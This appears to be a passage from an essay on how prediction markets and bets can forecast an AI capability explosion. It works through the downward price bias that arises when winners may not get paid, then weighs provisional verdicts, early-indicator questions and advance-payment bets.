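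This pushes prices towards No. Let p be the chance of an explosion, s the chance that a winner gets paid if it happens, and v the value of a dollar afterwards compared with a dollar in an ordinary future. If money is worthless in the cases where nobody gets paid, a bettor with no particular taste for risk will pay at most this much for a share that returns one dollar on Yes:

price = p × s × v / (p × s × v + 1 − p)

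If p is 30%, s is 60% and v is 1, the price is about 20 cents. If a dollar is worth half as much after an explosion, because AI has made most things cheap, the price falls to about 11 cents. Someone who expects money to be especially useful after an explosion would pay more. The price therefore depends partly on what people think money will be worth.

Using play money or reputation does not solve the problem, because a forecaster who wants the best expected score should still ignore any future in which nobody calculates scores. With the same p and s, a forecaster who believes 30% again maximises their score by answering about 20%. Resolving to No whenever the panel disappears would make this worse, since an explosion that caused a catastrophe would be recorded as no explosion. The illustrative question is annulled in that case instead, which avoids a false No but still leaves the forecast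 too low.

A faster verdict would help a little. The illustrative panel has nine months to vote, which gives companies time to produce records but could be too long if events are moving quickly. The panel could publish a provisional verdict 30 days after a window passes and release half of the winnings with it. The winners would have to repay that money if the final verdict were different, so the organisers would need to know that the winners could do so.

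Questions about early indicators can be resolved while institutions still work normally. Chan and colleagues find that if the length of tasks AI can do keeps growing as it has since 2024, AI would be able to complete projects that take experts several months by mid-2028. A question with that deadline could test the trend well before an explosion. Forecasters could also say in advance how the result would change their forecast of an explosion. For example, someone might give a 40% chance to AI reaching that level on time, and put the chance of an explosion at 50% if it does and 15% if it does not. Their overall forecast of an explosion today should then be 29%. In 2028 readers could check whether the forecaster moved to the promised figure, though they still would not know whether that figure was right.

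Payment in advance deals more directly with the risk that a winner never gets paid. The person who doubts the explosion pays first, so the person who expects it can spend the money before any catastrophe. If the deadline passes without an explosion, the believer pays back a larger sum. Suppose the doubter pays $100 on 1 January 2027 and will receive $150 four years later if no explosion has happened. At 4% interest, the $100 would have grown to about $117 by then, so the bet favors the believer if the chance of an explosion is above about 22% and the doubter if it is below that.

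The doubter, however, has to trust a believer who may see little reason to save for 2031. If the doubter applied a discount for the risk of default, the believer would get worse terms, and many people with strong views could not borrow much on their word alone. Collateral would reassure the doubter, but it would tie up the money that the believer wanted to spend.
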